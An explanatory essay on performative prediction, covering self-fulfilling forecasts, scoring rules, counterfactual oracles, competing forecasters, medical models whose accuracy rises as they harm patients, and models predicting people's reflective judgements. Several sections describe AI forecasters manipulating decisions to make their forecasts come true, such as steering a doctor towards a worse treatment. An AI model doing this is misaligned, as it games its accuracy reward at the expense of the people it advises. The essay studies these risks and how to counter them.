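The difficulty is that the cost of a small misreport is proportional to V″, which is about 17 million times larger at 2/3 than at 1/2. If the newspaper put one cent at stake on a small error near 1/2, it would have to put about $170,000 at stake on the same error near 2/3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparably strong guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

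The expert would also still choose between fixed points. Since e^(Kp) rises with p, she would forecast about a 92% chance of a run. Under the mirror-image rule, e^(−Kp), she would forecast about 9%. The newspaper could choose the second rule to save the bank, but it would then be rewarding an outcome as well as accuracy.

With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. The exponential trick fails because V would have to curve sharply, relative to its slope, in every direction a forecast can be wrong, and no convex function over the triangle of possible forecasts does that everywhere.

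### Training that leaves influence out

Retraining keeps the accuracy term and drops the influence term, so under a strictly proper scoring rule it can settle only on an honest forecast. In the bank example, it settles on 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and on 90% if the first forecast is above 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues find the same tendency in two other settings. In no-regret learning, a forecaster tries to do as well as the best alternative would have done if the outcome probabilities had stayed the same. They prove that her average regret goes to zero if and only if her average error does. In a prediction market where every trader is small, no one can move the price far enough to gain much from influencing the outcome, so the price ends up close to a fixed point.

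These methods make forecasts honest, but an honest forecast of 90% still ruins the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that at least the starting point would determine whether the bank survives, and the forecaster would have no incentive to favour the more predictable outcome. They suggest using such a forecaster only where there is a single fixed point and it is safe. To check that, the newspaper would need to know a lot about how depositors respond.

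### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a different solution for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

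I·S(p, y), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that are kept hidden, so those answers can't influence people. Under a proper scoring rule, it therefore does best by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody read its answer.

One test of the design used a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that stayed hidden. For example, it learned to forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, but the company earned 7.8 when people did read it. A correct published forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

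An investor who wants to know what the company will earn needs the figure of 10.5, while someone who wants to know how it would do without a published forecast needs 6. In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post about the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, one reader objected that a correct forecast of sunrise is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. The reply was that the term does fit better when at least two fixed points are possible, and that a single fixed point is probably safer. A single fixed point stops the forecaster from choosing between outcomes, but her influence can still be large. The company has only one fixed point, and publishing it raises the profit by 75%.

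A warning is more useful when it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. A counterfactual oracle can report an 80% chance of an accident even if publishing that figure leads people to prevent it. The paper also proposes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so real users still receive every answer. The quality of the forecast then depends on how well that model represents a situation that never occurs.

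Armstrong and O'Rourke's design has practical limits. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. The outcome also has to be observable when nobody has read the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, doctors have to try the treatment without seeing the forecast. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first will predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. If a language model writes a briefing along with its prediction, the developer would have to withhold both, because the briefing alone can influence the reader.

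A developer might instead ask a pretrained model to predict a world in which nobody reads its output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened and predict accordingly. The developer could make the situation less strange by committing in advance to ignore the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. But other AI systems might still predict what the model would have predicted, and people might act on those predictions. The paper concludes that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems, which is much harder to specify.

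### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each action that people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works, no single forecast is correct. But the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do. Such conditional forecasts work if they affect infections only through the policy. If the forecasts themselves frighten people into staying at home, they are performative too.

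Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity to mislead. Othman and Sandholm give an example with two actions, recast here as treatments. A patient has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment A and a 25% chance with treatment B, and her doctor chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the doctor chooses B, the worse treatment, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. The forecast for B is correct, and no one finds out that the forecast for A was false.

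Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general. One of their remedies is to score only the gap between the forecast and the frequency that follows it. The forecaster manipulates people to reduce the q(1 − q) part of her squared loss, so they subtract an estimate of it. If an event happens in a share s of n cases with the same forecast and action, the estimated squared error is

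(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if 30 of 50 patients recover after a forecast of 70%, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0049 = 0.0051. Subtracting the second term corrects for chance variation in s, so the estimate is right on average.

Under this score, the bank expert wouldn't score better by announcing that the bank was certain to fail, since all three honest forecasts have zero error. But the newspaper couldn't calculate the score for a single bank, because the formula needs at least two outcomes. In the medical example, lying about treatment A would no longer improve the forecaster's score, but it wouldn't worsen it either unless doctors sometimes used A.

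Another remedy pays the forecaster mainly for the decision maker's success, with a smaller payment for accuracy. She then wants the doctor to choose A. The decision maker must state what counts as success, and must know a lower bound on the gap in expected success between any two actions, so that the accuracy payment can be set too small to outweigh that gap.

### Setting forecasters against each other

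*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a competition between at least two forecasters, in which each one's reward is her own score minus the average score of the others. If a forecaster pushes the doctor towards a case that is easier to predict, everyone's score rises equally, so she gains nothing.

Suppose two forecasters advise the doctor, who goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one says 20% for treatment A and the other gives the true figure of 50%, the doctor chooses A. The first forecaster's expected squared loss is then 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses 0.09 to the second. If both say 20%, the doctor chooses B and neither gains. Either of them could then win 0.09 by switching to 50%, because the doctor would choose A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the doctor chooses the best action and both forecasters are honest about it. Among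 rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules have this property.

The proof depends on all the forecasters knowing the true probabilities. If a rival knows nothing and says 50% every time, a well-informed forecaster beats that rival by (q − 1/2)² on average, which is zero for treatment A and 0.0625 for treatment B. The well-informed forecaster then again has a reason to steer the doctor towards B.

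Hudson tested the idea with eight actions, eight outcomes and a randomly generated neural network that set the true probabilities. He deliberately rewarded the forecasting models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions they induced, but their accuracy across all actions first rose and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker did better. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and worked fastest when the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the same model. These versions disagreed a little, so the method seems to tolerate small differences in knowledge. The experiment used no real decisions or data.

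### Whether trained models use their influence

Pretraining doesn't determine whether a language model will act on these incentives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model's own predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so training neither rewards nor penalizes taking such influence into account. What the model does once people act on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalizes. The paper warns that a model might look for a forecast that makes itself true, such as a prediction that a share price will fall, which causes investors to sell.

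Hudson lists several ways this could arise without anyone intending it. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, or companies might keep the models that appear most accurate and so select for ones that influence outcomes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) adds that a learner can behave as if it had no incentive to influence people until a change in the training method reveals one, so good behaviour under one training method is weak evidence of how a learner will behave under another.

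*Actions Have Consequences* simulates a classifier that accounts for how its own prediction would change the outcome and chooses the prediction most likely to come true. On a breast cancer dataset with simulated outcomes, this greatly raised the classifier's accuracy in some settings. The paper warns that a model maximizing accuracy this way may prescribe too much or too little care. But the researchers wrote this decision rule themselves, so the simulations don't show that a model would learn it.

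No one appears to have directly tested whether trained forecasters seek fixed points. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to forecast real events. Such training can reward influence only if people or other systems see the forecasts before the events are decided.

The closest evidence comes from models that predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so a prediction that was accurate for the original model could be wrong for the trained one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated, which raised a separate predictor's accuracy on the model's behaviour from 73.0% to 78.5%, even though the predictor never saw the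 rules. When the stated rules were changed to fit the behaviour instead, accuracy barely changed (73.2%). The model became more predictable because its behaviour changed, but the training pushed it to follow its rules, so this is not evidence that the model was seeking predictability.

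## What data from a deployed predictor can show

When people act on a model's predictions, a drop in its accuracy doesn't always mean that something is wrong, although organizations usually monitor accuracy and treat a drop that way. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two models that hospitals use. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can give them follow-up care. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the predictions look wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment. The patient then dies and the prediction looks right, even if treatment would have saved her.

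*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical models focuses mainly on predictive performance. It also works out when such monitoring would miss a model that harms patients.

### A model that looks better because patients die

Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For a survival model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who survived got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

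In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

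The following survival rates are invented for illustration. The centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| Policy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that were in the group with the worse forecast. Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 deaths were among patients with fast ones, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so the AUC is 0.71. The model ranks patients better under the new policy, even though 20 more of them die.

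The squared loss of the original forecasts also falls, from 0.24 to 0.22. The 40% forecast for fast tumours is now 20 points too high, but deaths in that group have become so predictable that the loss falls anyway. If the centre retrains, the new model will predict 20% survival for fast tumours. It will be calibrated and stable, and doctors will keep withholding the treatment.

### A useful warning that looks wrong

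Now suppose doctors use a model to decide who should get a drug that prevents heart attacks. (These numbers are also invented.) Before the model was introduced, nobody got the drug, and 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients had heart attacks, which gives an AUC of 0.62. The doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 20.

The two groups now have the same rate, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. If the drug had worked better and cut the number to 10, the AUC would have been 0.40, and the model would have seemed to rank patients backwards. If a hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, heart attacks would rise again because the warnings had been preventing them.

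### When a rise in AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. The new model sorts patients into two groups by a single feature, and doctors treat a patient only if her predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Deploying the model therefore changes treatment for exactly one group.

They call a deployment harmful if it makes a group's expected outcome worse than it was under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises. This differs from the usual meaning of "self-fulfilling" because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In the radiotherapy example, survival in the fast group moved away from the 40% forecast, but the deployment still counts as self-fulfilling because the AUC rose.

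They prove that the AUC can't fall if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. Doctors now treat only the group with the higher prediction. They have either started treating that group, which raises its outcome rate, or stopped treating the other, which lowers that one's rate. Either change widens the gap between the groups, making them easier to tell apart. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, as the heart drug does, the gap narrows and the AUC falls.

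Harm depends on something else, namely whether doctors have withdrawn a treatment that was helping a group or started one that hurts it. The model's accuracy on historical data appears in neither result, so even an excellent validation study can't establish that using the model will help. Combining the two results gives eight cases:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
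|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the top row and the heart drug is in the bottom row. A rise in AUC is a bad sign in half of the rows, so interpreting it requires knowing whom doctors treated before they had the predictions and how they used the predictions.

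The table works because only one group's treatment changed, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group did better or worse. A real hospital will rarely have treated everyone or no one, and its outcomes may change for other reasons, such as a new drug introduced the same year. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model deployed without proper testing did harm.

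They also calculated the AUC before and after deployment for nearly 5,000 combinations of assumptions, in which treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5. Harmful deployments with a higher AUC occurred even when they kept only treatments that help patients on average, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Such harm therefore doesn't require extreme treatment effects, but calculations from assumed rates can't show how often it happens in hospitals.

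### Calibrated before and after

A calibration check would have detected the radiotherapy problem. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which was accurate before deployment, but only 20% survived afterwards. The same check would have flagged the heart model, which forecast a rate of 40% when the rate after deployment was 20%. A change in calibration can therefore show that deployment changed outcomes, but not whether the change was good.

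Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a converse. If the model's forecast for each group was correct before deployment and is still correct afterwards, each group's outcome rate hasn't changed, because the same forecast matches both the old rate and the new one. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome.

Calibration after deployment shows much less on its own. When the bank doubled its borrowers' default risk, its predictions were calibrated for those borrowers, but they would have been miscalibrated for similar loans at the ordinary interest rate.

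Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model calibrated in both periods is useless for treatment decisions. If radiotherapy did nothing for fast tumours, withdrawing it would leave survival at 40% and the model calibrated, but it would spare those patients the side effects, which was the centre's aim. The theorem shows only that using the model did not change the outcome it predicts.

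The theorem also concerns group averages. If withdrawing a treatment lowers survival from 40% to 20% in half of a group and raises it from 40% to 60% in the other half, the group's average stays at 40% and the forecast stays calibrated. The theorem also assumes that nothing else changed, since a better drug introduced at the same time could hide the harm from withdrawing the treatment.

### Why a complete log may not be enough

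These comparisons need data from before deployment. Often an analyst has only a log of people's features, the predictions they received and what happened to them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when such a log is enough to work out how predictions affect outcomes. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

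the average outcome for people with features x if someone gave them the prediction ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted for them. If the log determines M uniquely, researchers say that M is identifiable.

The log must at least include the predictions, which the researchers note are rarely in benchmark datasets. Without them, an analyst who fits outcomes to features will include the old model's influence in the fit. If raising a prediction by one point raises the outcome by α points, replacing the old model increases the fit's squared loss by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. For example, if α is 0.2 and the new predictions differ from the old by 30 percentage points, outcomes shift by 6 points and the loss rises by 0.0036.

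Recording the predictions is still not enough if each prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 20% default risk for borrowers who owe one year's income and 40% for those who owe two, and both figures turn out to be correct. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Each year's income owed adds 20 points to the risk, and the predictions have no effect.
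- Each year's income owed adds 10 points, and each point of predicted risk adds another half a point through the higher interest rate.

Both explanations fit the log perfectly. If the bank predicted 10% for someone who owes one year's income, her risk would still be 20% under the first explanation but 15% under the second. The log has no such case because the bank always predicts 20% for these borrowers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that M is never identifiable in this situation without further assumptions.

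Medical records have the same gap. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If the model predicts a lower chance for everyone who has had a stem-cell transplant, none of them will get ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would contain no evidence of it.

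*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prediction "operative" for such a patient, because it changes only how she dies, and "transformative" for a patient who would otherwise have lived. A log of predictions and deaths looks the same in both cases, so doctors can't use it to find out how many of their predictions were wrong.

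### Ways to separate the prediction from the person

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the log can be enough to measure how predictions affect outcomes. The most reliable is randomization. When the bank randomly assigns predictions of 10% or 30% to borrowers who owe one year's income, the two groups will default at the same rate if predictions have no effect. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point to the default rate, the rates will be 15% and 25%.

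A system may already contain some randomness, for instance because its operator adds noise to predictions to protect privacy. The log then identifies the effect of a prediction only if similar people had some chance of receiving it. Small amounts of noise support conclusions about small changes to the model. Randomizing credit scores would mean charging people random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say current regulation does not allow lenders to do. If predictions affect people only through a later decision, it is enough to randomize that decision instead of the prediction.

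Analysts can also use a threshold to estimate a prediction's effect. Suppose the bank's system labels borrowers only "low risk" or "high risk", and borrowers just below the cutoff are almost identical to those just above it. If the default rate jumps at the cutoff, the label probably caused the jump. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity, measures the label's effect on borrowers near the cutoff. To extend the result to everyone, the analyst has to assume that the label affects all borrowers equally.

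In the remaining situation, the deployed model must be more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the analyst knows that the direct effect of debt on default risk is linear, while the bank's predictions curve upwards as debt rises. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the predictions. If the default rate curves half as much as the predictions do, each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a percentage point to the actual risk.

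An analyst can separate the influence of predictions from the effect of debt only by restricting the possible explanations in advance. If debt has a curved effect, the analyst will mistake part of that curve for the influence of the predictions and will be unable to detect the error from the log. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think it reasonable to expect models to be more complex than the underlying causes. But a bank fits its model to real defaults, so curves in its predictions may well reflect curves in how debt affects borrowers.

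One experiment used 200,000 census records on people's incomes, with simulated responses to predictions. One model was trained on features alone and another on features plus the logged predictions, and both were then tested on how well they forecast outcomes after a change of predictor. When the logged predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, including them made the forecasts worse, because the model assigned the features' whole effect to the predictions. When the predictions were even slightly noisy, were rounded, or were more complex than the features' direct effect on outcomes, including them reduced the error to that of a model trained on data from the new predictor.

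The simulated people responded exactly as the theory assumes, with no effects beyond outcome performativity. Errors also grew the more the new predictor differed from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could look up the results online, and the department recommended that they prioritize students in the high-risk category.

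Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using data on over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The predictions ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 70% of those in the high-risk category.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if the warnings had worked, they should have been self-negating. The 70% figure doesn't show whether they were, because we don't know how many of these students would have graduated without a warning. The researchers therefore compared students just on either side of the cutoff between risk categories.

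Being placed in a higher-risk category made a student an estimated 5% more likely to graduate on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The data are compatible with a useful effect and with no effect. Restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system didn't resolve this uncertainty. The estimate applies only to students near a cutoff, so the effect on those at the highest risk could differ.

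Suppose for illustration that the warnings raised the graduation rate by five percentage points throughout the high-risk category. Without them, 65% of those students would have graduated, and the gap between the two categories would have been 32 points instead of 27. The warnings would therefore have made the system look slightly less accurate by helping students graduate.

The result may have been weak because schools had too little guidance and money to act on the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the system ran until 2023, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to a warning. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether schools offered help that failed or offered no help.

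Two randomized trials of similar systems also found little effect. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students and assigned roughly half to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but the trial found no effect on the other outcomes it measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to determine the effect on graduation, and many schools in the 2014 trial struggled to put the system into practice.

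The Wisconsin researchers, whose study appeared at a conference in June 2025, also argue that predicting accurately for individual students added little. Ten percent of the state's dropouts came from five schools. The researchers conclude that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual predictions did. This conclusion holds for any effect of help within their estimated range, provided the help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. They caution that it may not hold where schools are less segregated or the geography is different.

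### Measuring influence by experiment

Some predictors influence people much more than others, and a forecaster nobody listens to has no influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced the term performative power, which Fybish and Susnjak describe as a measure of the impact a firm can have on people's behaviour.

A search engine's predictions can be self-fulfilling, because it ranks highest the pages it predicts people will want, and people mostly click on the top results. Its logs can't show how many of a page's clicks came from its relevance and how many from its position, because the ranking is a fixed function of the page and the query. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt separated the two effects in 2024 with a browser extension that rearranged search results at random. They found that moving the top result down one place substantially reduced its clicks. This experiment is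 far easier than one on loans or cancer treatment, because clicks can be measured within seconds and swapping two links does little harm.

For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial that randomly selects which doctors get access to the model. The trial compares patient outcomes, not predictive accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors who used it. The trial would reveal this harm even though the model's AUC was higher where doctors used it.

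A trial is hard to justify when a prediction may lead doctors to withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors continued to treat despite a poor forecast. These patients can show that survival is possible after such a forecast. But doctors may have kept treating them because they saw signs of recovery that the model did not account for. Their survival rate would then overstate how often other patients with the same forecast would survive if treated.

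## Modelling predicted reflective endorsement

Suppose a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. It uses a language model to predict whether each resident would approve of the charge after informed reflection. The same model writes a briefing, which the residents read and think about for a day before they vote. The city then works out the agreement rate, the share of residents whose vote matched the prediction. If the rate is high, the city concludes that the model can predict what residents would want on reflection.

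This resembles the bank that made its own default forecasts come true, except that the bank could have lent at the ordinary interest rate to see what would have happened. There is no similar baseline for a resident's informed judgement, because she can't become informed until someone chooses which facts and arguments to give her.

### Why anyone wants such predictions

People often want things that they would reject if they knew more or had more time to think. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) argues that AI systems should act on what people would prefer after such thought, and calls the problem of computing these preferences "volition learning". One of its examples is hate speech moderation. A moderation algorithm with 20 yes-or-no settings has over a million possible versions, far too many to vote on. One alternative is to learn a model of each user's preferences and combine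 the models' choices.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for extremely advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Nobody can give people that knowledge and self-understanding, so the AI would have to predict what they would want. In a March 2023 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike proposed a way to build towards this goal with language models.

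More modest systems already exist. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews a user about her views and then takes part in deliberations when she is away. She can inspect and correct the output at any time.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system much like the city's. In one of their two studies, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. A language model used their comments on a few examples to infer which features they were relying on and suggest others to consider. After this dialogue, the participants labelled 50 scenarios, and a language model given the dialogue as context predicted their labels. Across both studies, with 30 participants in total, it was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the dialogue.

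The participants gave their labels after the dialogue, so accuracy may have improved because they told the model more about how they judge, or because its suggestions changed how they judged. Blair and colleagues want the dialogue to help people form their preferences, so they intend some change, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that change.

### How a prediction and a judgement come to match

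The simplest route is that the resident sees the prediction. If the prediction is that she would approve of the charge on reflection, she may treat it as advice or vote the other way to prove it wrong. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two. For some people an AI system predicted one box every round, and for others it predicted two. The researchers scored the system as accurate whenever the choice matched the prediction. Since each person got the same prediction every round, the system could score high without using any information about that person.

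The prediction can shape the briefing even if residents never see it. A model that predicts most people will approve may open with cleaner air and leave the cost to commuters until the end. People pick up this kind of emphasis. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users of DiaryMate, a tool that helps people write diary entries, adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own.

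The city could have the briefing written by a copy of the model that never sees the prediction, but the two copies would still share their biases. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found such a bias in predictions. They compared 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human decisions. Each pair had a base model and a version that developers had trained further to suit human preferences. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining, the base models predicted people better by nearly ten to one. The further-trained versions did better on one-shot textbook games and lotteries, where people follow theory more closely.

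A model with this bias might expect residents to weigh the charge the way economics textbooks describe, and write a briefing that encourages them to do so. Shapira and colleagues tested only predictions, so their results don't show whether the bias also affects what models write. Models might also assume that others share their opinions. *People will agree what I think* (2024) tests this by asking models what percentage of their peers would choose each option.

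Strictly speaking, a match that comes from shared bias is not performative, because changing the prediction but not the briefing would not change the resident's vote. The response function g(p) therefore leaves out the briefing's effect on the vote. The distribution map D(θ) includes it, since deploying a model also means using the briefings it writes.

The remaining route takes longer. If developers train the next model on the residents' votes, any influence the old model had on those votes becomes part of the training data. The next model then predicts the influenced votes and writes new briefings to match.

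### What the model should predict

The phrase "what she would endorse after informed reflection" can refer to several quantities, and the city has to choose one before it can say whether a prediction was right.

It could name a baseline procedure, such as having residents read a briefing that a panel of experts wrote before the model made any predictions, and then think for a day. If 55% of residents would approve under this procedure, the correct forecast is 55%, even if 76% approve after reading the model's briefing. To check such a forecast, the city has to put some residents through the baseline procedure.

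The target could instead be the judgement residents will reach with the materials they are about to get. The correct forecast is then 76%. The city tests this target when it compares predictions with votes. But the model chooses the materials, so it can make more than one forecast correct.

The third possibility is to average over many procedures. Suppose 80% of residents would approve after a briefing that leans towards the charge and 30% after one that leans against it. The average is 55% with equal weights and 67.5% if the favourable briefing gets three times the weight. The choice of weights therefore matters as much as the choice of a single procedure would.

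### Preferences that form during reflection

Many psychologists and economists reject the picture used so far, in which a resident already has a considered judgement that a good procedure would bring out. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people construct their preferences while being asked about them. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. The order of questions in a survey also affects the answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference is itself an intervention in how the preference forms.

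If that is right, no single baseline is the true one. Each procedure helps produce its own answer, so a better procedure won't reveal an answer that the worse ones distorted.

Treating full information, plenty of time and calm, rational thought as the best conditions for reflection is itself a preference about how to form preferences, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Someone who feels that her true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of her life could reasonably reject a procedure that asks her to set emotion aside. Designers already choose a procedure for their users. According to *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), reflection assistants often treat reflection as reasoning and steer people towards more reasoning. The paper's own assistant also asks people to examine their emotional and intuitive thoughts.

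This affects the three targets differently.

- **A named procedure.** The forecast still has a definite right answer, since 55% either would or would not approve after the experts' briefing. But the city can no longer call this what residents "really" think. It has to defend its choice of procedure.
- **These very materials.** The forecast is as easy to check as before. But since the model helps to produce the judgement, a correct forecast can't establish that the judgement was there beforehand.
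- **An average.** The figure depends on which procedures are on the list and how much weight each gets. It would be more informative to publish the range, here 30% to 80%, alongside the average.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) also objects to replacing deliberation with predictions, because democratic politics is valuable partly for how it changes people's preferences and forms new ones collectively. A city that acted on predicted endorsements without holding the discussion would lose this benefit, even if the predictions were right about the named procedure.

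The constructive view has limits. Kanwal and Tran themselves report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A resident who has campaigned against the charge for years will probably reject it under any reasonable procedure. The city can find out how much its choice of procedure matters by trying several on small groups. If they all give about 55%, the city can use that figure as a baseline, even though nobody has shown that it is the only legitimate one.

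### Three response functions

How the predictions develop depends on how residents respond to them. The three responses below are invented examples. In each, 55% of residents would approve under the baseline procedure. The model starts with a forecast of 90%, and after each vote the city retrains it to predict the share who approved. For simplicity, the forecast is the same for everyone.

**Averaging.** The vote is a compromise between the baseline and the prediction:

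g(p) = 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6p.

**Averaging with a moving baseline** uses the same formula, but each result becomes the next baseline, in place of 0.55. This could happen if residents keep the views they formed and repeat them to their neighbours.

The model writes its briefing to suit the majority it predicts. If it forecasts more than 50% approval, 80% of residents approve; otherwise, 30% do.

| Round | Averaging: forecast → result | Moving baseline: forecast → result | Leaning briefings: forecast → result |
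|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% → 76% | 90% → 76% | 90% → 80% |
| 2 | 76% → 67.6% | 76% → 76% | 80% → 80% |
| 3 | 67.6% → 62.6% | 76% → 76% | 80% → 80% |
| 4 | 62.6% → 59.5% | 76% → 76% | 80% → 80% |

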